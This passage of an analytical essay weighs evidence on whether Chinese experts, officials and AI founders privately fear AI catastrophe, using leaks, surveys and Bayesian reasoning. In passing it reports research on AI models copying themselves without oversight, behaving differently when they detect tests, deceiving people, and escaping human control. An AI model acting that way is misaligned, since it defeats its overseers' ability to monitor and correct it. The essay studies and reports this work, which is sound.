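But officials and Party writers now describe the danger just as strongly in texts that needed no foreign agreement. Qing's warning in *Qiushi* is stronger than anything the London statement says about loss of control. Xi wanted countries to forestall loss of control, while the London signatories treated it as a later problem. By 2026 the scientists' statements stood out more for the remedies they proposed than for how they described the danger.

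This difference between scientists and officials isn't unique to China. The organisers of one intergovernmental meeting on AI in the summer of 2026 received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, governments were the only group to put building countries' own AI capacity first, and most other groups put safety first. So Chinese officials would probably sign milder texts than Chinese scientists even if both could speak freely.

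### Do officials prefer "human control" to a named catastrophe?

Chinese officials have followed this pattern in talks with the United States since 2024. In Lima, Xi agreed to human control of nuclear decisions, and at meetings in Washington and Shenzhen he asked for human control of AI. None of the published results of those meetings describes how AI might kill large numbers of people or what would happen if control failed.

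Bletchley is the clear exception among texts that China signed with other governments. The pattern is weaker in texts that Chinese officials write for themselves. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, opens with a vague reference to "unparalleled risks and challenges", in Geopolitechs' translation. But the regulators' frameworks describe a struggle for power between humans and machines in some detail. Chinese officials are evidently willing to name a catastrophe, but mostly in technical guidance and not in agreements with a rival.

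"Human control" is a convenient phrase because each government can interpret it differently. DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's July speech doubted that China's leaders necessarily meant the same thing by it as foreign safety researchers do. An essay published in the Party's theory journal the day before the speech suggested a wider meaning that included preserving human judgement and power. An American negotiator may take the phrase as a promise to prevent runaway systems, while a Chinese official may also be thinking of who controls the technology and how it affects society.

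American preferences may also explain the mild wording of the 2026 texts. ChinaTechNews noted that Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, responded to the September agreement by warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". If Chinese negotiators had proposed stronger language about catastrophe, the Americans might well have refused it.

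## Do private views differ from public ones?

There is little evidence of what Chinese AI experts think in private, and what exists doesn't reveal a large hidden fear of catastrophe. The best evidence is a leaked meeting record in which DeepSeek's founder spoke to investors for four hours about building AGI and never raised its dangers. Other evidence suggests that Chinese companies know more about their models' risks than they publish.

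Leaks are useful evidence of private views because the speakers didn't expect outsiders to read their words. Testimony from people who attended private talks is weaker, because they choose what to report and often want the talks to continue. General impressions of what "Chinese researchers" think are weaker still. Surveys about the Communist Party use the best methods, but they don't ask about AI risk.

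### What Liang Wenfeng told investors

In May 2026 Liang Wenfeng held a closed online meeting with investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round. The host asked them not to pass on sensitive details, such as how many chips the company had. In late July a purported transcript spread across the Chinese internet as a PDF. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026) translates much of the discussion and warns that Liang hasn't confirmed it. State-owned Yicai reported on the transcript anyway, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*.

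The transcript is probably genuine, though its garbled passages make the exact wording unreliable. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) notes that Bloomberg had not verified it, but cites sources who said that DeepSeek had suspended a second funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports about his comments. A forgery might have frustrated him just as much, but DeepSeek could have said the transcript was fake.

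Liang's private and public statements about his ambitions match. He told the investors that AGI came before profit. The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025) reports that he had already named AGI as DeepSeek's ultimate goal in two interviews with the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr.

Private and public views differ more on danger, and the public view was, unexpectedly, the gloomier one. In November 2025 Liang sent a senior researcher, Chen Deli, to represent him at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Chen's remarks, summarised in Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025), were much more pessimistic than anything Liang told investors six months later.

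| Subject | DeepSeek in public | Liang to investors |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | AGI | AGI |
| AI that surpasses people | It could become an independent "subject" of intelligence | No ceiling is in sight, and AI can speed up AI research |
| Replacing workers | Within 10 to 20 years this could destabilise the social order | An AI that keeps learning could do an employee's job |
| What companies should do | Warn society about job losses, and later act as "guardians" of human safety | Build models that first help DeepSeek to build better models |
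| Main risk | Social disruption; in technical papers, misuse and untrustworthy agents | Losing staff |

Chen's fears were mostly about jobs, a subject on which the authorities prefer people to stay calm, so he was not just repeating a safe phrase and probably meant what he said. But the contrast between him and Liang may only show that DeepSeek employs people with different views.

Liang's silence about danger is, by itself, weak evidence that he is unworried. Founders who are raising billions of dollars have little reason to tell investors that their product might kill everyone. Suppose a worried founder would mention the danger at one investor meeting in five, and an unworried founder at one in 50. If we start with a 50% chance that Liang is worried, his silence at one meeting lowers it only to about 45%.

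Liang expected AI to learn continually, then to develop its own next version, and only after that to master robotics. He liked this order because it would save his team work. He thought the change would be gradual, with no critical point, though progress might stop being linear once AI sped up research. That September, Chinese regulators called for vigilance about a "self-accelerating trend" in AI, which Liang had seemed to look forward to.

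Fear of the authorities doesn't explain his silence well, because he was candid about more sensitive subjects. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* quotes him telling investors that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He also admitted that China was a year or two behind the United States. If he was willing to say this to a large group of investors, he could surely have repeated Xi's line about human control.

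But Liang was still speaking to an audience. He said the government wouldn't give him a cent, although Fan and Li list a state investment fund among DeepSeek's backers. ChinaTalk thinks he was probably assuring investors that he would manage their money carefully. If the fund's staff attended, Liang was also talking to part of the state.

The simplest reading is that Liang doesn't think much about catastrophe, or didn't in May 2026. ChinaTalk noticed that the dangers of AGI never came up at the fundraising meeting, and suggests that he may be less worried about the consequences of a race. But one meeting is too little evidence to rule out that he discusses those dangers with colleagues.

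### Tests that DeepSeek didn't publish

In 2025 the South China Morning Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly evaluated its models for "frontier risks", the severe dangers of the most advanced systems. Chang and Hsiao repeat the report in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* and add that DeepSeek could not be reached for comment. According to CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Quietly Tests Safeguards Against AI Self-Replication*, a repost on a cryptocurrency site, the tests focused on whether the models could copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks. Nobody has published the results or said when the tests took place.

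If the report is right, DeepSeek was paying more attention to loss of control than outsiders could have known, and it had kept the promise it made in the December 2024 safety pledge to test its models. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, saw such commitments as an opening for American and Chinese companies to agree on safety measures.

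The tests don't show that anyone at DeepSeek was frightened. Engineers may have run them out of curiosity, to keep up with American laboratories, or because they expected the regulator to ask, since the CAC's framework warns about AI that copies itself.

Chinese companies seem to keep the results quiet mostly for commercial reasons. Sarah Sun, who runs the Singapore nonprofit AI Governance Exchange, says that American companies publish risk assessments partly because these help them raise money, while in China a model that looks risky has trouble winning acceptance from regulators and investors. Even a reassuring result could hurt a Chinese company, because customers would learn that there had been something to check.

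Censorship is a less likely reason for DeepSeek's silence than its need to sell its models, because Zhou Bowen's state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published similar findings. Chang and Hsiao describe research in which the laboratory examined DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models and warned that AI systems might copy themselves onto other machines without human oversight.

DeepSeek does publish some safety results. In September 2025 it reported in the journal *Nature* that R1 and V3 did slightly better than OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o on standard safety tests but were vulnerable to "jailbreaking", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) called this a significant shift towards openness for a Chinese company. A company can promise to fix a vulnerability to jailbreaking, but it is much harder to reassure customers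 about a model that might copy itself.

### What people in private talks report

Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar who told the *Global Times* that Amodei was protecting his company, has also written about taking part in private talks with American experts. Her essay appears in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a volume from CISS, the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings. She writes that she has personally observed that many experts on both sides "share similar concerns about the future trajectory of AI development". She lists loss of control, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the misuse of biology among the subjects they discuss in private.

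Xiao has attended conversations that outsiders haven't, but she also has a reason to stress agreement, because she is deputy director of CISS and her essay asks both governments to support more such talks. The experts invited to these talks are also unlikely to be typical. Her essay singles out cyberattacks and biology as the areas needing the most attention, and mentions loss of control only once.

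She also doesn't say that her Chinese colleagues are more worried in private than in public. Many of the scientists who attend such talks have signed public warnings, so the "similar concerns" may be the ones they have already published.

Westerners who know China's AI world give a mixed picture:

- The Canadian computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton visited Shanghai in 2025 to discuss the risks with government representatives. Chang and Hsiao report that he told the Financial Times that many Chinese regulators trained as engineers and had a nuanced understanding of existential risk.
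- Sheehan told the American journalist Derek Thompson that people concerned with AI safety in the United States interpret each new development as a step towards AGI, and that China's political leaders don't. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, interviewed a dozen experts.
- Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI more seriously than most people believe. In his view, they see themselves as fast followers and expect to "piggyback" on American work on alignment and security.

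Hinton was describing regulators, Sheehan was describing political leaders, and Chorzempa was describing companies, so all three could be right. None of them compares what the same person said in private and in public, a comparison that would reveal preference falsification.

Chorzempa's account would explain a good deal about founders, because a founder who expects American laboratories to solve the hardest safety problems has little reason to worry about those problems or discuss them. Liang's remarks to investors fit this fairly well, though he was talking about performance, not safety. He said that being behind had an advantage because it gave DeepSeek more time to find cleverer methods.

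Foreigners can also misjudge Chinese views if they rely on published research. In an essay that Thompson quotes, Zilan Qian argues that Chinese scientists expect AGI to emerge slowly through robots and contact with the physical world, while Americans imagine software rapidly improving itself. But Liang, the founder of China's best-known AI laboratory, put robots last, after self-improving software, which is closer to the view Qian attributes to Americans.

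### Do Chinese researchers find AI safety absurd?

Lao Mein, a pseudonymous writer on the internet forum LessWrong, makes almost the opposite claim to Xiao's. Lao Mein says that neither China's leaders nor the researchers who advise them are really concerned about AI safety. According to Lao Mein, the researchers privately consider it "utterly deranged" and treat it at most as a formality for dealing with Western academia, like the phrases about diversity and conflicts of interest that Chinese scientists learn to include in papers for Western journals.

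Some Chinese researchers plausibly tell foreigners they are more concerned about AI risk than they really are, which would be a form of preference falsification. A sentence about safety is easy to add and may help them publish a paper or get an invitation.

But Lao Mein names no adviser who has said such a thing and cites no document. One reader complained that the writer's main post on the subject contained almost no evidence. The most specific evidence in that discussion concerns coworkers, who typically said that AI risk sounded interesting and that they might change jobs if someone paid well for work on it, then went back to their tasks. Lao Mein also wrote that AI safety isn't a strange idea in China, and that people think about it briefly and mostly forget it. This describes indifference, which is much milder than finding the subject deranged.

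The claim also implies that researchers sound worried to foreigners and unworried at home. But prominent scientists such as Zeng Yi and Xue Lan sounded at least as alarmed at home as abroad. Lao Mein could still be right about less famous researchers, who leave fewer speeches to compare.

A commenter on the main post, a Westerner who had done business in China, thought that most senior Chinese leaders were engineers and that in private they readily engaged with arguments about safety and side effects put in technical terms. The commenter also thought that they were better than Western leaders at recognizing credible experts, and that emotional appeals from Western intellectuals persuaded nobody.

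The reply also rests on one person's experience, at least some of it old. The commenter's main anecdote is about paying rent with shoeboxes of banknotes when Hu Jintao led China, before 2013. Hinton's impression of the regulators gives the argument some independent support. But a leader who will listen to an engineer's argument isn't necessarily worried yet, so the reply is about whether someone could persuade China's leaders, not about what they already believe.

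Lao Mein endorsed the reply, so the two disagree less than they first appear to. Both think arguments from Western activists sound odd in China. Their exchange is a reason to doubt that Chinese researchers who use Western safety language mean the same thing by it as Western researchers would, but it can't show how many privately reject the idea.

### What an anonymous professor said

Anonymous research can reveal views that people hide, if they trust the anonymity. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with elite AI researchers and identifies them only by number. Participant 12, a professor from China, reported discussing an intelligence explosion with people on Weibo who didn't think it was possible, or thought it was years away. The professor also said that Chinese AI companies "just want to use AI to make some money".

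Other participants with experience of Chinese research communities also described widespread scepticism. The interviewers call their international comparisons speculative because they had so little data. They also didn't set out to measure how common any view was, so we can't estimate from their interviews what share of Chinese researchers fear a catastrophe.

The anonymity probably protected the professor from casual readers, though a colleague might recognise the description. This hardly matters, because the professor had already raised the subject on Weibo without anonymity and was repeating what people had said there. The study therefore gives no sign of a hidden opinion, and it suggests that many Chinese researchers who seem unworried about runaway AI really are unworried.

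Their scepticism doesn't need a political explanation either, since participants from Germany and Britain described similar doubts. One PhD student contrasted these doubts with "Silicon Valley's completely different mindset".

### How much do people in China hide in surveys?

Political scientists have tried to measure how many Chinese people conceal their opinion of the Party. They use list experiments, which let people express a sensitive opinion without revealing it to the interviewer.

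Researchers divide respondents at random into two groups. The first group sees a list of harmless statements, and the second sees the same list with one sensitive statement added, such as "I support the Party". Everyone says only how many of the statements they agree with. Because the groups are otherwise alike, the difference between their averages estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement:

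share who agree = average of the second group − average of the first group

If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.1, about 60% of people support the Party. If 90% say they do when asked directly, about 30% of the population is hiding a different view.

*Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* reports two surveys in which more than 90% of respondents expressed support for the Party when asked directly, but list experiments put support between 50% and 70%. The paper treats the lower figures as upper bounds on actual support, because some people may have been too nervous to answer honestly even in the list experiments.

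Other estimates are lower. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg 2018) found that self-censorship raised apparent support for the regime by 16 to 22 percentage points. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang 2023) confirmed that people overstate their trust in the central government, but also that a majority do trust it. A reasonable benchmark is therefore that about 15% to 40% of people hide a critical view of the political system.

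Even at the higher end, most people who express support mean it. If 90% say they support the Party and 60% really do, two out of three professed supporters are sincere, and a foreigner who dismissed every approving statement as forced would be wrong most of the time.

Applying this benchmark to AI risk would be a mistake, because people in China know which answer about the Party is safe, whereas official texts support both warnings about loss of control and calls for rapid adoption. People who hold either view have no obvious reason to lie about it. The benchmark is more relevant to opinions that the official line excludes, such as the view that the Party's own use of AI is dangerous.

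Robinson and Tannenberg found more self-censorship among wealthy, urban and younger people, and among women. Many AI researchers are young and well paid and live in big cities, so they may hide their views more than the average person does. But comparing groups is difficult. Yang and Lü, who studied political trust in China, found that it is hard to know in advance whether bias from self-censorship makes a statistical relationship look stronger or weaker than it is.

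Researchers would struggle to run a useful list experiment on AI scientists because the method needs a large sample. If answers typically differ from the average by about one statement, an experiment with 1,000 people in each group would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. With 100 in each group, the margin would be about 28 points, too wide to tell whether a third of the profession is hiding something or almost nobody is.

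### Which way the distortion runs

A speaker can overstate concern in public or understate it, and the evidence points in different directions for different groups.

| Evidence | How it reached the public | Speakers | Likely distortion in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang transcript | Unconfirmed leak of a closed meeting | Founders | Little about ambition; DeepSeek may sound more worried than Liang is |
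| Unpublished tests | Unnamed sources told a newspaper | Companies | They understate how seriously they check for severe risks |
| Xiao's testimony | She published it | Scientists and scholars in dialogues | Little, on whether AI is dangerous |
| Lao Mein's claim | Pseudonymous forum posts | Researchers who deal with Westerners | They overstate concern to foreigners |
| Participant 12 | Anonymous quotation in a study | Ordinary researchers and company staff | Little; many seem sincerely unworried |
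| List experiments | Academic studies | The general public | People understate criticism of the Party |

The evidence of understatement is strongest for companies, and it concerns what they know about their own models more than what they fear. Liang's meeting and DeepSeek's tests are compatible, since engineers can check whether a model copies itself while their founder thinks mainly about making it more capable. A Chinese company that says nothing about safety may still have done safety work, and its founder may not be secretly frightened.

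There is only weak evidence that the scientists who have warned about catastrophe were exaggerating. Only Lao Mein's claim directly supports this, and the scientists' statements in Chinese count against it. The scientists are more likely to be hiding doubts about their own government, as the list experiments suggest many Chinese people do.

Officials' private views are the hardest to judge. Hinton met some officials and Sheehan studies them, but neither reports an official saying in private that AI is more or less dangerous than the government says.

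## How should an outsider weigh a statement made under these constraints?

A statement is evidence that a speaker privately thinks AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe only to the extent that someone who thinks so is more likely to make it than someone who doesn't. If both are equally likely to make it, the statement is no evidence of what the speaker believes, however alarming it sounds.

### The arithmetic

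Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, turns this principle into a calculation:

chance the speaker is worried = *p* × *w* ÷ (*p* × *w* + (1 − *p*) × *u*)

Here *p* is the outsider's estimate, before hearing the statement, of the chance that the speaker was worried. *w* is the chance that a worried speaker makes the statement, and *u* is the chance that an unworried one does.

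All the numbers below are invented, because nobody has measured how often worried and unworried Chinese experts speak.

| What the speaker does | If worried (*w*) | If unworried (*u*) | Result from even odds | Result from a 20% start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a warning at a foreign forum | 60% | 40% | 60% | 27% |
| Gives a warning in Chinese before the official line allowed it | 30% | 5% | 86% | 60% |
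| Repeats a line that leaders have already endorsed | 80% | 60% | 57% | 25% |
| Says nothing | 70% | 95% | 42% | 16% |

Suppose there are 200 scientists, half of them worried. At foreign forums, 60 of the worried and 40 of the unworried give warnings, so 60% of those who warn are worried. In Chinese, before the official line allowed such warnings, only 35 scientists give them, but 30 of the 35, or 86%, are worried. Although most worried scientists keep quiet in the second case, a warning there is better evidence that the speaker is worried, because an unworried scientist has hardly any reason to give one.

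Silence moves the estimate very little. It lowers even odds only to 42%, because most worried people say nothing either.

When leaders endorse a warning, repeating it becomes weaker evidence of what the speaker believes. Since Xi's speech in July 2026, more people can safely talk about loss of control, including people who don't much care about it. To someone counting such remarks, concern would seem to rise even if nobody had changed their mind.

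Even odds may be too high a starting point for officials, and 20% might be closer for a typical one. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported in September 2026 that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, and The New York Times found that doomsday warnings feel remote and Western to many people in China. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority, because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon. For a scientist who has published on the subject, a starting estimate above 50% could be reasonable.

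An outsider can also easily count the same evidence twice. A scientist who has warned about extinction once will be asked to do so again, and by the tenth speech may simply be saying what audiences expect, so the later speeches add much less evidence than the first.

### What to check in a real statement

A remark to a purely Chinese audience usually deserves more weight than the same remark at a foreign forum. Foreigners can reward scientists who sound worried about AI with invitations and offers to co-author papers, which gives scientists who aren't worried more reason to sound as if they are. But a speaker may also want to please someone in a Chinese audience, such as an official who decides on the laboratory's budget.

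Readers who know a statement only in English should look for the Chinese text and ask which version came first and who edited the other. Zeng Yi's call for caution in the *People's Daily* appeared later in *China Daily* without its evidence or its reference to developed countries.

The date of a statement matters most when the official line has moved. A warning about loss of control from 2021 is better evidence of what the speaker believes than one from August 2026, because anyone who warns about human survival can now quote *Qiushi*. An opinion that stays the same while the line changes is also informative. For example, politics probably had little to do with Huang Tiejun's forecast for AGI, which Logogram notes was about 2045 in 2015 and much the same in 2024.

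A warning about AI is better evidence of concern when it could harm the speaker's own interests, because that risk discourages unworried people more than worried ones. A scientist who annoys an employer by warning about AI probably thinks the warning is important. Zhang Bo, by contrast, may benefit from talk of danger because it could bring customers to his AI security company. An official who reads out an agreed text takes no personal risk, so the words reveal policy and hardly anything about the official.

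Detail beyond the set phrases suggests that a speaker has thought about the subject independently, but it doesn't show that they are afraid of AI. Zhang Bo has often said that intelligence and control conflict, and that machines can't become intelligent if they must obey people completely. This is hard to reconcile with the official phrase about AI always remaining under human control, so he can't have taken the idea from that phrase. But he seems to accept some loss of obedience as necessary for intelligence.

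We can try these checks on a remark by Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports him saying that recursive self-improvement will require international cooperation, so that the whole world is safe. Tang named a specific process, which counts in favour of real concern, but regulators had already raised it, and calls for international cooperation are a stock phrase. The remark also doesn't restrict Zhipu, which can continue working on its "fully self-training" model until governments agree. If a worried founder had a 50% chance of saying this and an unworried one 35% (invented numbers again), the remark would raise a 50% probability that Tang is worried to only 59%.

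### Sincere, performative or strategic?

Western analysts disagree about whether Chinese talk of AI safety is sincere, a performance to gain status, or a strategy for national advantage, but they are often looking at different speakers.

Logogram makes the best case that such statements are sincere by pointing out that speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences can't be aimed at foreigners. If the speeches were part of a campaign to deceive the West, it was very poorly executed and mainly made the Chinese public more aware of AI's dangers.

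This rules out one motive but leaves others. A scientist in a Chinese lecture hall may want to look farsighted to colleagues, or to persuade a ministry to fund safety research. Logogram itself suspects that some newcomers to the subject are performing.

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that China's efforts on AI governance are strategic, because a country whose rules become the international norm gives its own companies an advantage. If other countries adopted Chinese standards, Chinese developers could export their models more easily, while American ones would face extra costs and political dilemmas. They cite a UN meeting on May 5, 2026, at which China's vice minister of science and technology promoted the country's role in shaping global rules, and Zeng and Xue's appearance on Bernie Sanders's panel a week earlier.

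Wong and Fedasiuk add that Chinese regulators think of model safety first as the regime's security. For example, a safety benchmark from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology tests models on "sensitive politics", including territorial claims and history. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites another study that found political requirements increasingly built into the country's technical standards for generative AI. If the Chinese government exported those standards as "AI safety", it would also export some of its censorship.

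Wong and Fedasiuk are persuasive about what the Chinese government gains, but they don't show what anyone believes. The government would want to write international rules whether or not its officials feared AI, so its diplomacy is weak evidence of whether they do. Wong and Fedasiuk say themselves that China would benefit even if its engagement were "more performative than substantive". Their argument fits Zeng especially badly. He told the Sanders panel that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence safe, which seems unlikely to promote Chinese models.

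An outsider might also suspect that Chinese leaders mean a loss of social control when they talk about "loss of control". In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, Lee (2026) argues that Americans are debating safety against speed while China is mostly debating control against speed. Lee thinks the party-state's immediate concern is whether AI will weaken its hold on information, data and social order, and questions whose control Xi means when he asks for human control.

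*Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the American podcast Cognitive Revolution about a two-week visit in July 2026, considers this reading and calls it incomplete rather than wrong. In the Shanghai speech, Xi said that safeguards against loss of control must improve faster as the technology does, and he spoke of living alongside machines that think. Both remarks would be strange if the only worry were dissent.

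The two kinds of control may also support each other. Thorbecke argues that a leadership obsessed with control has little incentive to leave autonomous machines unchecked if they might threaten the Party's power. An official could therefore sincerely fear runaway AI for purely selfish reasons.

Scientists who warned early, in Chinese, and to Chinese audiences were most likely sincere. National advantage is enough to explain what diplomats say, though some may also be worried. Performance probably explains more of the statements from people who joined in after the subject became respectable.

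### Research papers

What people do is usually better evidence than what they say, because acting takes time and money. Researchers in China published a couple of papers a month on the safety of advanced AI in 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026, according to Concordia AI's database, as described on the Cognitive Revolution podcast. The podcast's host guesses that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred a month.

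EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives more precise figures from Concordia AI's July report. The count rose from about 36 in June 2025 to 57 in April 2026. The report identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. Zhou Bowen's Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote about one paper in ten.

Much of this Chinese research examines the subjects that worry Western researchers most, such as whether models can copy themselves, whether they behave differently when they detect a test, and how they deceive people. A team that spends months on such a question is doing more than repeating a slogan.

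The growth in papers on AI safety shows that it is now a normal research field in China. It is weaker evidence that the people in the field expect a catastrophe, because academics need publications and a fashionable subject provides them. A podcast host asked a professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether colleagues traded estimates of the chance of doom over lunch. The professor said no, and asked whether Americans really did that. The professor's colleagues hadn't read "AI 2027" either, because it was "too political".

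### Who pays for safety work?

For years, wealthy donors in the United States have funded small groups working on AI catastrophe, often when universities found the idea odd. China has no comparable nonprofit sector. Nick Corvino wrote in an October 2026 ChinaTalk essay, cited by EconoTimes, that independent safety researchers have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs open to them.

The available statistics can't confirm this. Chinese charities received 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research, but nobody has worked out how much of that reached AI safety. Foreign donors face a separate obstacle, because an overseas nonprofit must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for temporary projects has to pass through the partner's bank account.

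The scarcity of funding for independent groups in China is poor evidence that nobody there is worried about AI, because Chinese charities generally depend on official tolerance. A 2023 amendment to the Charity Law states that charitable work upholds the Party's leadership. A rich founder who feared AI might find it safer to fund a university laboratory than an independent group. But the scarcity does affect what outsiders hear. In the United States, people at independent groups can criticise AI companies without risking a university post, and China has very few people in that position.

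### What companies and ministries do

Chinese AI companies appear to publish few safety test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports on a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. The researchers could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, and only nine had those results by launch.

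Cognitive Revolution reports that five of ten Chinese developers publish safety evaluations, which sounds much better. Both figures can be right, because a company that publishes tests for one important model and none for 50 others counts as a publisher in one tally but adds almost nothing to the other. The companies could also have tested models privately, as DeepSeek reportedly did.

Several companies have since gone further, according to Thorbecke. Tencent's 81-page report on its Hy4 model includes outside evaluations of severe risks, which no major Chinese AI company had published before. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Zhipu released GLM 5.3 in stages after security reviews.

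Moonshot's decision is probably the most informative, since customers generally want a more capable model. But the security minister also worries about hacking, so the company may have been protecting itself from the government. Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed, but a closed model is also easier to charge for.

The government has been willing to slow companies down. For roughly six months in 2023, it kept Chinese developers from launching their rivals to ChatGPT while regulators wrote the rules. Those rules were largely about content, so the delay is good evidence of how much officials value control over information, but little evidence of whether they fear human extinction from AI.

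People who worry about catastrophic risk also seem to have little power in the bureaucracy. Lee says the Ministry of State Security and the CAC favor control, while the state planning commission and the industry ministry favor speed. The frontier-risk community, which includes the Shanghai AI Laboratory, some academics and to a degree the science ministry, appears to have far less authority than either group. Lee found little sign in public military doctrine of anyone arguing for restraint.

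There is some evidence on the other side. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen chairs a standards working group and used its first meeting to ask for work on frontier risks before they arrive. He shares his influence there with vice-chairs from bodies that include a research institute of the public security ministry. Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning commission, also said recently that no company, industry or country could handle AI safety alone. This is slightly more telling than the same remark from a safety institute, though it is still an approved sort of thing to say.

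### Is AI following the path of climate change?

Chinese leaders have changed their minds about a global danger before. Chan (2026) argues in *How China became climate-pilled* that they long regarded climate change as mostly someone else's problem. China helped found the UN's climate science panel in 1988 but resisted binding emissions limits because it badly needed energy. In the 1980s and 1990s, peak electricity demand often exceeded supply by 10% to 20%. Some Chinese commentators wrote of a "low-carbon conspiracy" by the West to hold the country back, much as the *Global Times* wrote of a "Cold War playbook" in 2026.

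Chan thinks the turning point was a four-year study by twelve government agencies, published in 2006, which found that warming already threatened China's ecosystems and food supply. Chinese officials had now documented climate change as a Chinese problem, so a scientist could press for action without seeming to take the West's side. In 2011 the government made clean technology central to its five-year plan. Public denial of climate change then stopped, though Chan says it is unclear whether censors helped stop it.

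Before 2011, when Chinese climate sceptics still spoke publicly, a Chinese commentator who expressed alarm about the climate was probably alarmed. After the sceptics went quiet, an outsider couldn't tell how many had changed their minds. If the Party fully adopts the fear of runaway AI, Chinese experts will probably sound unanimous about that too, and it will be harder to tell what each of them believes.

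Chan also makes a good case that the leaders are genuinely concerned about the climate. China has plenty of coal, so a government that cared only about energy security would have kept burning it and wouldn't work so hard to cut emissions from steel and cement. Eco-Business' *How climate became China's strategy for survival and security* puts more weight on national survival and security, but that is compatible with sincere concern. It is harder to find an AI policy that only fear of a catastrophe would explain, because content control, defence against hackers or commercial interest could account for most of what the government has done so far.

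The comparison with climate policy may fail. By acting on the climate, China built an industry that sells solar panels, batteries and electric cars to the world. A country that slows its AI development gets nothing similar to sell and may fall behind a military rival. Tests, monitoring and safer products fit the climate pattern much better than a slowdown does.

Officials could also see droughts and floods inside China, whereas the best-known cases of AI escaping its limits are American. Chinese researchers are starting to produce their own evidence. Thorbecke describes a Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University that tested five leading open-weight models and found the basic ingredients of a loss of control already present and measurable. These tests are still far from equivalent to a study by twelve government agencies.

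Even sincere concern about climate change didn't quickly lead China to restrain its emissions. In 2007, a year after the national study, President Hu Jintao still said that rich countries should cut emissions first and that developing countries' priority was growth. China emitted 11.9 billion tons of carbon dioxide in 2023, according to Breakthrough Institute's *Six Things the Climate Movement Gets Wrong About China*, nearly a third of the world's total from fossil fuels and industry. The 2011 plan came 23 years after the climate panel was founded, while AI companies now release new models every few months.
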